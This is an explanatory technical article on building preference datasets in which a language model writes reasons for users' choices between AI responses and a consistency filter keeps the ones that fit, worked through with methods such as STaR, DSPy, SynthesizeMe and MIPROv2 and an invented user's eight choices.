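# Rationale-filtered preference data: generating reasons for user choices and keeping the examples that fit them

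## What rationale-filtered preference data is

Rationale-filtered preference data are records of people's choices between AI responses, each paired with a written reason for the choice. Users rarely give reasons, so a language model writes them afterwards. Because the model may write a bad reason, a record is kept only if its reason leads a language model to the response the person picked. Developers use the data to predict what a user will prefer next and to train models that judge responses.

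Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a blood-pressure tablet. One answer is six friendly paragraphs with no sources, and the other is four sentences with links to two pages of a national health service. The user picks the shorter one. A language model might explain the choice by writing that the user wants sources for medical claims, dislikes long answers, or dislikes chatty openings. Each reason fits this choice, but they lead to different predictions when the longer answer is the one with sources.

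A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response the user chose. A rationale is a written reason why the user chose one response over the other. Developers train a reward model to predict which response a person will prefer, and a generative reward model writes a rationale before it gives its verdict. A consistency filter keeps an example only if its rationale leads to the choice the user made. Some filters have a model write a rationale and a verdict without seeing the label, then compare the verdict with the label. Others start from a rationale whose writer knew the label. *Recon* (2026), a method for modelling what users do, gives such a rationale to a model that cannot see the user's action and checks whether that model can recover the action.

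### What a label leaves out

Reward models usually rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers the response $y_w$ to the response $y_l$ depends on the gap between their scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

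Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices probable, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

This loss depends on the two responses only through the difference between their scores. Scoring the short, sourced answer higher lowers the loss, whether the higher score comes from its length or its sources. *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales* (Just, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who prefers a longer response in one case because it is comprehensive and a shorter one in another because it is concise. If a model has learned to rely on length, these two labels conflict. Preference attribution is the problem of working out which difference between the responses caused the choice, including the difficult question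 of whether it was content or style.

A large pool of data eases the problem. Among thousands of pairs, there will be many in which the sourced answer is the longer one, so the competing explanations predict different choices. A single user usually supplies only 5 to 15 pairs, according to *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025). One of the paper's two data sources, the public Chatbot Arena dataset, holds 33,000 conversations from 13,383 people, or about two and a half each.

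It is hard to tell from 5 to 15 labels which traits explain a user's choices. If twenty traits have nothing to do with the user's taste and each favours one response or the other at random, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them matches every label after five pairs. With fifteen pairs, the chance falls below 0.1%. But people are inconsistent, and if an analyst allows up to three exceptions in fifteen, the chance rises to about 30%. Real traits are also correlated (sourced answers tend to be longer), which makes them even harder to separate.

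A rationale adds the language model's general knowledge of why people choose as they do, which the labels do not contain. For example, people who ask about drug interactions often want sources. This knowledge can make the rationale wrong when the user is unusual, because the model will tend to write the typical person's reason.

### Where the filter came from

The filter began in work on arithmetic and quiz questions, where the label is a correct answer and not somebody's taste. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had large sets of questions with known answers but only a handful with written-out reasoning. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, makes the missing reasoning in a loop:

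1. Put a few worked examples in the prompt (ten, for instance) and have the model write a rationale and an answer for every question.
2. Keep the rationales that end in the known answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write a new rationale. Keep it if it ends in the correct answer, but leave the hint out of the stored example, as though the model had reasoned unaided.
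4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and return to step 1 with the result. Stop when accuracy levels off.

Without step 3, the loop would stall. Training maximises the expected number of correct answers, and in the gradient, the term for each sampled rationale $\hat r$ with answer $\hat y$ is multiplied by 1 if $\hat y = y$ and by 0 if not. A question that the model always fails therefore contributes nothing to the gradient. The hint lets the model work backwards from the answer to a rationale, but it also weakens the check, since the answer is already in the prompt.

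On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, reached 72.5% accuracy with the method and 68.8% with the method but no hints. The same model reached 60.0% when trained on the answers alone, and a fine-tuned GPT-3 about thirty times larger reached 73.0%. In the final round, GPT-J produced a passing rationale unaided for 78.2% of the training questions, and hints added another 8.5%, about two in five of those it had failed. Hints mattered much less on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where they added only 0.5% of the training data and accuracy was 10.7% with them and 10.1% without. The share of failed examples that hints recover will probably vary a good deal with the task.

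Every preference pair is a binary decision, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that binary decisions "yield many poor rationales." A random pick between two options is right half the time, whatever the reasoning, compared with 20% of the time among five. They call filtering out bad reasoning in binary decisions an open problem. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, did not help. It produced more correct answers from incorrect reasoning, and the models trained on the results were worse.

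*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) builds a similar keep-if-correct rule into a programming library, but puts the examples it keeps into prompts and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A developer writes a program made of several language-model calls and specifies only the inputs and outputs of each, and the library fills in the prompts. Its simplest tool for this, BootstrapFewShot, needs the program, a small training set and a metric that accepts or rejects a final output. It runs a teacher program on one training input at a time and records the input and output of every call as a trace. Unless the developer names another teacher, it uses the same program with no examples in its prompts. If the final output passes the metric, each call in the trace becomes a worked example in the prompt for that step; otherwise the library discards the trace. It continues through the training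 inputs until it has enough examples. The developer has to label only the final outputs, because the successful runs supply the intermediate ones.

A companion tool chooses among the examples that pass the filter. It shuffles the training set, draws a random number of examples, builds a program from them and scores it on a validation set. It repeats this several times (16 by default in the published pseudocode) and keeps the best program. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a step-by-step program scored 63.0% on development questions when its prompt held plain questions and answers, 78.6% with reasoning that people had written, and 80.3% with reasoning that this procedure had generated and selected. On the larger test set, human-written reasoning scored 72.4% and generated reasoning 72.9%, so for this task filtered machine-written reasons worked about as well as human ones.

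In the same experiments, the simplest program had a field for the answer and none for reasoning. After two rounds of bootstrapping, its accuracy on the development questions rose from 24.0% to 64.7%. Khattab and colleagues looked at the prompts and found worked examples with the reasoning written inside the answer field, which had passed because the metric checked only the final number. The unrequested reasoning was useful here, but dataset builders face the same general problem, since a filter keeps any example that passes its check, including examples with features nobody asked for.

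The same method works for preferences with little change. The question becomes "which of these two responses did the user choose?" and the label serves as the known answer. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) presents the STaR procedure in this role, as groundwork for a judge that reasons before it picks. Unlike the answer to a sum, which is correct for everyone, a label records what one person chose on one occasion, possibly in a hurry.

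### What the filter removes

"Filtering" can mean several operations that produce quite different datasets. The mildest removes only the rationale, keeps the pair, and has the model try again, as STaR does with hints. *Judging the Justification* (2026) gets a similar effect by sampling eight judgments for every pair, three from GPT-4o and five from the much smaller Qwen3-8B, and ranking every correct verdict above every wrong one. It discards a pair only if all eight are wrong. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) applies a finer test to recommendations. It samples several rationales for each choice and keeps the best one, but only if that rationale makes the user's actual choice more probable than the user's history alone does.

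A stricter filter drops a pair as soon as the model picks the wrong response. BootstrapFewShot does this when it makes a single pass, and Ryan and colleagues apply the same rule to a user's choices. If there are only ten pairs to begin with and the model picks correctly 60% of the time, one attempt at each pair leaves six on average, while four independent attempts at each leave between nine and ten. With retries, however, the share of pairs that survive is no evidence that the reasons are good, because a model choosing at random would keep five pairs on average after one attempt and more than nine after four.

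DSPy's random search selects whole sets of examples. It scores each set by how well it helps a model predict other choices, so a rejected set may contain no faulty rationales. Unlike the other two operations, it uses evidence from outside each pair. It also needs pairs to test on, and a user with only ten can hardly spare any. If the developer supplies no validation set, the DSPy pseudocode tests on the training set, so the score counts correct predictions of choices that are already in the prompt. Anyone judging a dataset made this way should check whether the developer supplied a separate validation set.

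### What the survivors are for

The examples that pass the filter can go straight into the prompt of the model that predicts the user's next choice. The prompt then includes a few earlier pairs, each with its rationale and label. This suits a single user because it needs no training, and a person can read every example.

A model can also use the examples that pass the filter to write a persona, a short description of a user's tastes inferred from their choices. Ryan and colleagues use the examples in both ways. A persona gives each rationale a wider effect. If "dislikes long answers" was the wrong reason for the ibuprofen choice, the persona may present it as a lasting trait of the user.

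The third use is training a generative reward model, usually on pairs pooled from many sources. *Libra* (2025) samples judgments from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, keeps those that agree with the original preference annotation, and fine-tunes a 32-billion-parameter model on them. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trains judges that handle images as well as text. It also requires the model to pick the right response in both orders of presentation, which filters out judgments that simply favor the first response. Its preference pairs are synthetic, so there is no user's reason for the rationales to match.

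Training can also use the failures. *Judging the Justification* pairs the best and worst judgments from each mixed pool and trains the model to favour the better one. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes V-STaR, a successor to STaR that trains a verifier on both right and wrong solutions, with reported accuracy gains of 4% to 17% on code and mathematics benchmarks.

Agreement with the human label has become the main training signal for reward models, as well as a filter. According to *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), generative reward modelling relies primarily on a reward of 1 when the model's verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. The paper adds a separate reward for the rationale, because a model can reach the right verdict by faulty logic.

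### Rationales without a filter

Written reasons can improve preference training with no consistency filter at all, and the clearest case is the work of Just and colleagues. They took two public preference datasets, drew 12,000 training pairs from each, and asked an off-the-shelf model to explain why the chosen response was better. In most experiments the explainer was Mistral-7B-Instruct, the same model they went on to train. They then extended direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with one further term:

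$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the rationale, not a score, $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the new term. The model learns both to favour the chosen response and to produce the rationale.

On the Orca dataset, ordinary DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% against the starting model after 9,000 pairs. With rationales, the model reached that rate after 3,000 pairs and later exceeded 66%. These win rates may overstate the improvement. GPT-4o judged the responses under a prompt that asked which was more "helpful, harmless, and concise", which gave shorter answers an advantage, and rationales had cut the average output length from 2,021 to 364. However, the models trained with rationales also did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, which includes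 a length-controlled score, so brevity probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

Just and colleagues gave the explainer the label and one of two prompts, which asked for either a general or a detailed rationale. They did not test individual rationales against the choice, but they did measure the effect of damaging the whole set. When they shuffled the detailed rationales among the pairs, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the originals. When they reversed the meaning of the general rationales, the resulting model won 10% and lost 87%. They left methods for controlling quality to future work.

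So the content of the rationales matters, and gross errors do severe damage. Neither experiment would detect a subtler error, where a reason is relevant to the pair and favours the right response but was not the user's reason. "The user dislikes long answers" may be an example.

A consistency filter would catch most reversed rationales, but it too would accept a rationale that only restates the user's choice. The theory in the paper's appendix shows why. Just and colleagues reduce a rationale there to the response it supports, $R$, and measure how much $R$ reveals about the label $Z$ once the prompt and responses $S$ are known. This quantity, $I(Z;R \mid S)$, is zero when the rationale supports the chosen response only half the time and reaches its maximum when it always does. If the user chose the second response, then "the second response is better" is a perfect rationale by this measure.

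## A complete procedure for one user's choices

SynthesizeMe, a method by Ryan and colleagues, turns one user's recorded choices into a prompt that combines a persona with a few of the user's earlier pairs and their rationales. A language model given this prompt predicts which of two new responses the user will prefer.

Ryan and colleagues first put the user's conversations in time order and split them into three parts. The earliest 50% supply training pairs, which the model will try to explain. The next 20% supply validation pairs for choosing between competing sets of explanations. The last 30% supply target pairs, which are used only in the final test.

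### The algorithm

Write a pair as $(x, y_1, y_2, z)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and the label $z$ is 1 or 2. The core of the method is a routine called Bootstrap, which takes a set of pairs $D$ and some context $c$ about the user. For each pair, it does the following:

1. Show the model the prompt, both responses and the context, but not the label.
2. Have the model write a rationale $r$ that explains which response the user might prefer, and then a prediction $\hat z$.
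3. If $\hat z = z$, keep the pair with its rationale. Otherwise discard it.

The model therefore writes the rationales without seeing the user's choice. Its instructions are to make one to three guesses about the user's tastes, and they include the words "It's okay to be wrong".

SynthesizeMe first runs Bootstrap with no context, so the rationales are speculation about a stranger. It does this ten times, each time on a random subset $D_i$ of the training pairs, and gets ten sets of surviving examples. To compare them, it puts each set into the model's prompt and counts how many validation choices the model then predicts correctly. The best set wins:

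$$i^* = \underset{i \in \{1,\dots,10\}}{\arg\max}\ \text{Acc}\big(\text{Bootstrap}(D_i, \varnothing),\ D^{\text{val}}\big)$$

A single call to the model then turns the winning set, $\mathcal{R}^* = \text{Bootstrap}(D_{i^*}, \varnothing)$, into a persona $\pi$, following a persona-writing prompt $\Theta$:

$$\pi = \text{WritePersona}(\mathcal{R}^*;\ \Theta)$$

Finally, SynthesizeMe runs Bootstrap ten more times with the persona as context. The model writes new rationales, and the same validation pairs decide which set of examples goes into the finished prompt beside the persona:

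$$j^* = \underset{j \in \{1,\dots,10\}}{\arg\max}\ \text{Acc}\big(\text{Bootstrap}(D_j, \pi),\ D^{\text{val}}\big)$$

One sentence in section 3.2 of the paper reverses the selection rule and describes rejecting rationales that improve prediction on the validation set. The formulas and the paper's overview of the method both keep the set of rationales with the highest accuracy, so implementations should follow the formulas.

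Ryan and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Without context, the model should write the same rationale and make the same prediction for a given pair every time. A pair that fails in one trial will then fail in all ten, and the trials differ only in which pairs they draw. The routine in the DSPy programming library instead samples at a temperature of 1.0, according to DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, so a pair can fail in one trial and pass in another.

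### An invented user with eight pairs

Suppose a user called Ines has made eight choices, starting with the ibuprofen question. She wants sources for anything that could harm her or cost her money, and otherwise likes a friendly tone. She doesn't care about length. The procedure has access only to her choices, not to these preferences.

| Pair | Request | Response Ines chose | Response Ines rejected | Use |
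|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is ibuprofen safe with my blood-pressure tablet? | Four sentences, two links | Six friendly paragraphs, no links | Training |
| 2 | Can my landlord keep my deposit? | Long answer with links to the law | Two sentences, no links | Training |
| 3 | Write a birthday message for a colleague | Two warm lines | A long formal paragraph | Training |
| 4 | How do I descale a kettle? | Three chatty sentences | Twelve numbered steps | Training |
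| 5 | Are sprouting potatoes safe to eat? | Long answer with a link to a food agency | Short answer, no link | Validation |
| 6 | Suggest a film for tonight | Three titles in a friendly sentence | Fifteen titles with plot summaries | Validation |
| 7 | Which vaccines do I need for Kenya? | Long answer with links | Short answer, no links | Target |
| 8 | What should I pack for a week's hiking? | Two chatty paragraphs | A short checklist | Target |

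With no context, the model gets the first three training pairs right. It writes that this user wants a quick answer about ibuprofen, detail and proof about the deposit, and a brief, personal birthday message. For pair 4, about the kettle, it writes that the user wants clear steps, and it predicts the numbered list. Ines chose the chatty answer, so Bootstrap drops the pair.

Any trial can therefore keep only pairs 1, 2 and 3, and there are just seven ways to choose at least one of them. Ten trials have to repeat some sets:

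| Pairs kept | Trials | Prediction on pair 5 | Prediction on pair 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Wrong | Right | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | 5 | Wrong | Right | 1 of 2 |
| 1, 3 | 2, 8 | Wrong | Right | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | 3 | Right | Wrong | 1 of 2 |
| 1, 2 | 4 | Right | Right | 2 of 2 |
| 2, 3 | 6, 9 | Right | Right | 2 of 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 7, 10 | Right | Right | 2 of 2 |

With the sets that lack pair 2, the model predicts that the user will choose short answers everywhere, and with pair 2 alone it predicts long ones. Five trials get both validation choices right. The formula doesn't break ties, so suppose we keep the earliest of the five, trial 4. The birthday message passed the filter, but it is left out because trial 4 did not draw it.

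The model now writes the persona from pairs 1 and 2: "A busy, practical person who prefers short answers to everyday questions and wants detail and proof on legal matters." The part about short answers comes from the ibuprofen rationale, which did not account for the links. The persona does not mention a friendly tone, because the two examples that showed it were removed.

The model then goes through the training pairs again with this persona in its prompt. Pairs 1, 2 and 3 pass as before. Pair 4, which the filter had dropped, now passes too, because the persona includes a liking for short answers and three chatty sentences are shorter than twelve steps. The choice is back in the data, but the reason given for it is false.

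Suppose the first of the ten new trials draws pairs 2 and 4, keeps both, and predicts both validation choices correctly. No later trial can beat that score, so these two pairs go into the finished prompt. On the two target pairs, the model gets the vaccine question right because it resembles the deposit question, but gets the packing question wrong because it expects Ines to prefer the shorter response.

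Pairs 1 and 3 may still appear in the prompt without rationales. Ryan and colleagues allow up to four examples without reasoning, in addition to those with rationales. DSPy takes these from the labelled training pairs that supplied no rationales. A "discarded" pair may therefore lose only its rationale, while its label still affects the predictions.

The procedure requires few model calls for one user. If every trial ran through all four training pairs and both validation pairs, Ines would need 60 calls for each of the two sets of ten trials and one for the persona, or 121 in all.

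### How MIPROv2 improves the persona-writing prompt

The persona-writing prompt $\Theta$ starts as a short instruction to build a concise persona from the user's past judgements and the reasons for them. Ryan and colleagues optimised it once, across many users, and then reused it for new ones. They optimised it on PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people from around the world and several chatbots, often about values and controversial subjects. They then applied the optimised prompt to Chatbot Arena without further tuning.

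A good $\Theta$ produces personas that help a model predict choices. To score a candidate, the optimiser has the model write a persona for each of a group of validation users, $\mathcal{U}_{\text{val}}$. These are whole users set aside for tuning, 65 of them in PRISM. It then measures how much the personas improve accuracy on those users' target pairs, compared with a judge that has no information about them. As an average over users, the goal is:

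$$\Theta^* = \underset{\Theta}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}_{\text{val}}|}\sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}_{\text{val}}} \Big[\text{Acc}\big(\pi_u(\Theta),\ D_u^{\text{tgt}}\big) - \text{Acc}\big(\varnothing,\ D_u^{\text{tgt}}\big)\Big]$$

The search tool is MIPROv2, a prompt optimiser in DSPy. Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, describe the design. Applied to $\Theta$, it works as follows:

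1. Collect worked examples. The model writes personas for training users, and the optimiser keeps those that improve the judge's predictions. It assembles 20 candidate sets of these examples.
2. Draft instructions. A language model writes 20 candidate instructions after seeing a summary of the data, a summary of the program and some successful examples.
3. Search the combinations. There are 400 ways to pair an instruction with a set of examples, and the optimiser runs 30 trials. A statistical model estimates from the scores so far which combinations are promising, and proposes the next one to try.
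4. Confirm the leaders. Most trials use only a small random batch of users, which makes their scores noisy. After every few trials, the optimiser tests the combination with the best average on the full set, and it finally returns the best of those it has tested in full.

Step 1 applies the keep-if-correct filter to personas. The subtraction in the formula would make no difference if every candidate were scored on the same users, since the score without a persona doesn't depend on $\Theta$. It probably helps in small batches, where one candidate may happen to get users who are easier to predict.

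A builder should read the optimised prompt before using it, because it can apply details about some users to others. The prompt for Llama 3.1 8B includes an instruction to imagine being a detective on a mysterious case, which is odd but probably harmless. The prompt for Llama 3.3 70B specifies a persona that reflects an interest in art, social justice and the environment, and that acknowledges "the user's struggles with pessimism and hopelessness". These details presumably describe someone in the training data, but the prompt applies them to every user.

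The sample personas that Ryan and colleagues publish for one PRISM user show signs of this. The user's conversations covered recipes, a television series about a football club, and organised religion. Gemini 2.5 Pro's persona adds that the user appreciates "contemporary approaches", may want to create "positive change", and seeks information on art. All three additions closely match the wording of the Llama 70B prompt. The personas also differ on how much detail the user likes. Llama 8B's describes a user who values usefulness over elaborate answers, while Llama 70B's describes one who appreciates detailed information.

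### Choosing among ten sets with a few held-out pairs

Ines had only two validation pairs, which is normal. In the benchmark that Ryan and colleagues built, the median Chatbot Arena user has seven pairs, so a 20% share is one or two. The median PRISM user has 22, so the share is about four. But PRISM users have a median of only five conversations, so all four pairs may come from the same conversation. They can even come from a single turn, because Ryan and colleagues convert a choice among several responses into every possible pair. Four responses make six pairs, and the answers to those six are far from independent.

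Suppose a user has five validation pairs, which is generous, and that all ten sets of rationales are worthless, so a model using any of them simply guesses. There are 32 equally likely patterns of right and wrong guesses, and six of them have four or more right. The chance that at least one of ten independent sets does this well is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{6}{32}\right)^{10} \approx 0.87$$

So a builder who sees a winning score of four out of five has learned very little. Even a perfect five appears 27% of the time. The problem shrinks as the number of validation pairs grows, but slowly:

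| Validation pairs | Chance that the best of ten guessing sets scores 80% or more | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 97% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 10 | 43% | 74% |
| 20 | 6% | 67% |

Every set in the table has a true accuracy of 50%, and the amount by which the winner's score exceeds that is called the winner's curse. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) gives the general rule for prompt optimisers that the expected false gain grows with the number of candidates and shrinks only with the square root of the number of test items. In the table, going from five pairs to twenty roughly halves the excess, from 33 points to 17. In one of the paper's runs, the only edit that passed selection raised the selection score by 0.8 points but lowered the test score by 6.2.

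This calculation assumes independent trials, but real trials draw from the same few training pairs, so their sets overlap and tend to make the same mistakes. If all ten sets made identical predictions, the chance of seeing four or more right would fall to that of a single set, about 19%. The real chance for ten trials is probably between 19% and 87%. But SynthesizeMe reuses the validation pairs for the final ten trials, and with twenty independent sets the chance would rise to 98%.

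An inflated score does no harm by itself if all the sets are equally good. But a few validation pairs often fail to identify a set that is better, which is a more serious problem. Suppose one set gives 70% accuracy, the other nine give 50%, and ties are broken at random. Choosing with five validation pairs finds the better set about 30% of the time, compared with 10% for choosing blindly. Choosing with twenty pairs finds it about 61% of the time.

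Experiments on prompt selection gave similar results. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) tested whether a handful of labelled examples is enough to choose a good prompt. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation, which tests on each part of the data in turn, picked the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for chance. Across models, the chosen prompts were better than average but 5 to 7 percentage points below the best. Cross-validation would let Ines test on all six of her earlier pairs, but these results suggest the improvement would be modest.

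The problem persists with current models. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) ran loops in which a model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a fixed set of items. The final score on those items exceeded accuracy on fresh ones by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

They also tested MIPROv2 itself on TREC, a set of questions to sort by type. It gained 11.4 points on fresh items with 256 validation items, but only 5.8 with 16. GEPA, another prompt optimiser, gained about as much with 16 items as with 256, though its reported gains were far too high with 16. Even 16 items is several times what most users can supply, and their choices are noisier than answers to these tasks, so selection for a single user is probably even less reliable.

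Ryan and colleagues found that accuracy improved with more trials, though the search took longer to run, so the search has some value. But that result is an average over many users, and it can't show whether the search chose well for any one of them.

The procedure needs a rule for ties between candidate sets of examples. The random-search tool in DSPy, which follows the same pattern as SynthesizeMe's trials, replaces its best candidate only when a later one scores higher. It tests three fixed candidates before any random ones, starting with a prompt that has no examples. If there are two validation choices, a model that is right 55% of the time will predict both correctly without examples in about 30% of cases. No later candidate can then beat that prompt, so the tool returns an empty set, which leaves no rationales for writing a persona. The tool's `restrict` option can exclude the fixed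 candidates. When several sets tie, taking the largest is a sensible default because it avoids discarding passing rationales just because of the order in which the trials ran.

The winning validation score should not be used to measure quality. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives the standard remedy of choosing with one set of labelled data and reporting results on another. Hu and Tang tried this with 64 items their loops had never used for selection. This removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. No single user in these datasets has 64 pairs to spare, but a builder can pool the target pairs of many users.

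### What to log

Most of the problems above are invisible in the finished prompt, which contains only the winners. A builder needs records from each step to find them:

| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Splitting the pairs | The time, conversation and turn of each pair; whether it serves for training, validation or target; the order in which the model sees the two responses |
| Writing rationales | The model version, full prompt and temperature; every rationale and prediction, including the failures; the number of attempts per pair; any other labelled pairs in the prompt |
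| Choosing a set | The pairs each trial drew and kept; its prediction on each validation pair; the number of distinct sets; the number of ties and the rule that settled them; the score with no examples |
| Writing the persona | The exact examples the model received; the version of $\Theta$; the persona itself, with the pairs that support each claim in it |
| Choosing the final examples | Each pair's rationale before and after the persona; any pair whose result changed; which examples in the prompt have a rationale and which have only a label |
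| Optimising $\Theta$ | The users in each split; the score of every trial and whether it used a batch or the full set; the final prompt, with a note of any details that describe particular people |

For Ines, the record of changed results would show that the kettle question failed without the persona and passed with it. Comparing the question's two rationales would show that the explanation changed from clear steps to short answers, and that neither rationale mentioned tone.

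DSPy's random search already saves the score, the individual results and the random seed of every candidate. DSPy's bootstrap routine turns only passing attempts into examples, so a builder has to save the failures separately. This is easiest to do in the metric that evaluates each attempt, because it receives both the original pair and the model's full output.

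## Writing candidate reasons with the choice hidden or shown

A filter can only keep reasons it is given, so the prompt that produces them matters a lot. A builder must decide whether the model sees the user's choice, whether it explains one response or both, whether it writes freely or picks from a list, and whether it may decline to answer.

Ines's question about descaling a kettle shows what each decision changes. Suppose she chose this answer because she liked its friendly tone: "Easy one! Half vinegar, half water, boil it and leave it for an hour. Rinse it well and you're good to go." She rejected an answer with twelve numbered steps, including unplugging the kettle before emptying it and boiling fresh water twice to remove the taste.

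### Hiding or showing the label

Without the label, the model predicted that Ines would choose the numbered list for the kettle question, so the filter dropped the pair. A model shown that she chose the chatty answer won't make that mistake, but it will write something like "The user is practical and prefers quick, simple instructions", which supports her choice but gives the wrong reason for it.

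Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, show how easily a model can do this. In their method, persona inference, a language model receives a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, and writes one sentence of the form "The user is [attribute] and prefers [explanation]". They ran it twice on every pair, the second time with the labels swapped so that the rejected response appeared as the user's choice. GPT-4o then read each persona and picked the response such a user would prefer.

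With personas from Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o picked the intended response 91% of the time, and this rate differed by only 6 percentage points between true and swapped labels. A consistency filter would therefore have accepted almost as many reasons for the swapped choices as for the real ones.

Suppose good reasons lead to the chosen response, and so pass the filter, 90% of the time. If the label is hidden, bad reasons pass about half the time, so passing multiplies the odds that a reason is good by about 1.8. If the label is shown, bad reasons might pass 85% of the time, and passing would multiply the odds by less than 1.06.

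A label-shown rationale can also pass the filter by describing the chosen response instead of the user. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, the question was about stealing someone's identity, and the persona described a security-conscious user who would rather have practical advice on self-protection than a list of things not to do. A reader can easily infer that one response offered such advice and the other simply refused. A ban on copying doesn't prevent this kind of leak. The prompt had told the model to leave out specific details of the responses, and three doctoral students found that personas rarely copied text.

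When the label is hidden, the filter tends to drop the pairs where the user's taste is unusual. One compromise is to show the label only after a first attempt fails, as STaR does with its hints. The builder should record which rationales came from the second attempt, because passing the filter is much weaker evidence when the label was shown.

### Reasons for one response or both

Swapping the labels also produces a useful description of a user who would prefer the rejected response. For the kettle question, it might be "The user is careful and prefers complete instructions in the right order."

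Balepur and colleagues argue that such personas describe real but less common needs. They sampled 300 pairs from each of four public datasets, which cover advice questions, Reddit answers, conversations with an assistant, and memory aids for learning vocabulary. GPT-4o compared the quality of the two personas for each pair, and their win rates differed by about 10 points on average in three datasets and by 30 in the fourth. The doctoral students rated 80 personas from the advice dataset and found both kinds plausible, but expected those for rejected responses to fit fewer people.

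In another test, they had models pick between the two responses, then pick again after seeing both personas. Models switched 36% of the time when they had first picked the chosen response and 49% of the time when they had first picked the rejected one.

These results show that a model can make a plausible case for either response, but not that either case was the user's reason, because the datasets don't include users' reasons. In the Reddit data, the "chosen" answer is the one with more upvotes, so it doesn't represent a single user's choice. Personas were least accurate for the memory aids, and Balepur and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to ask people for their reasons in specialised tasks like this one.

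Adding the personas for rejected responses helped little in training a model to tailor its answers. Those personas were more useful as a test, because ordinary preference training had prepared models poorly for the needs they described.

For a single user, the second persona makes the case for the rejected response, which helps show how much the choice reveals about that user. If the model can make a good case for both kettle answers, the choice probably depended on taste, and the pair is worth keeping. If the only case for the rejected response is that some people don't mind factual errors, almost everyone would have made the same choice, so it reveals little about this user. Adding the second persona takes one more model call for each pair.

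### Estimating which reasons a person holds

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, have a model list reasons for both options before anyone has chosen, then use a person's choices to estimate which reasons matter to them. They first build a set of named preference dimensions:

1. Sample 100 pairs of options, from very similar to very different.
2. Have a model imagine a large, diverse group of people and write five reasons to choose each option. Each reason must name one general taste, without mentioning the options themselves.
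3. Merge the reasons into themes and the themes into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as conciseness or emotional resonance.
4. Have the model compare options on each dimension, in both orders, and turn its consistent verdicts into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula.
5. Find the direction in an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, that best predicts the scores for each dimension. This makes it possible to score new options without asking the model again.

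For a person's choice number $t$, let the vector $u_t$ hold the differences between the two options on these dimensions, and let $y_t$ be 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 if not. The method estimates a vector of weights $\theta$, with one weight for each dimension:

$$\hat\theta = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ -\sum_{t}\log\sigma\big((2y_t-1)\,u_t^\top\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

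The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, restricted to the named dimensions. The second keeps the weights small, which matters when there are few choices. The third pulls the weights towards $\bar\theta$, an estimate based on the person's own corrections, and disappears if $\mu$ is 0.

Here is a simplified version for the six of Ines's choices that are not reserved for the final test. Each entry is 1 if the chosen response had more of the quality, −1 if it had less, and 0 if there was no clear difference.

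| Choice | Brevity | Warmth | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Deposit | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Birthday message | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kettle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Potatoes | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Film | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 1$ and no corrections, the kettle choice alone gives brevity and warmth the same weight, 0.34, because that pair doesn't separate them. All six choices together give weights of 1.01 for sources, 0.54 for warmth and 0.41 for brevity. The order is sensible, but the weight for brevity is still a good deal too high, because in three of the choices the warmer response was also the shorter one. Only the other three help to separate the two qualities.

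A single weight for sources also can't represent that Ines wants them for medical and legal questions but not for birthday messages. Balepur and colleagues note that, similarly, a persona drawn from one choice can't show that a user likes short answers about news and long ones about food.

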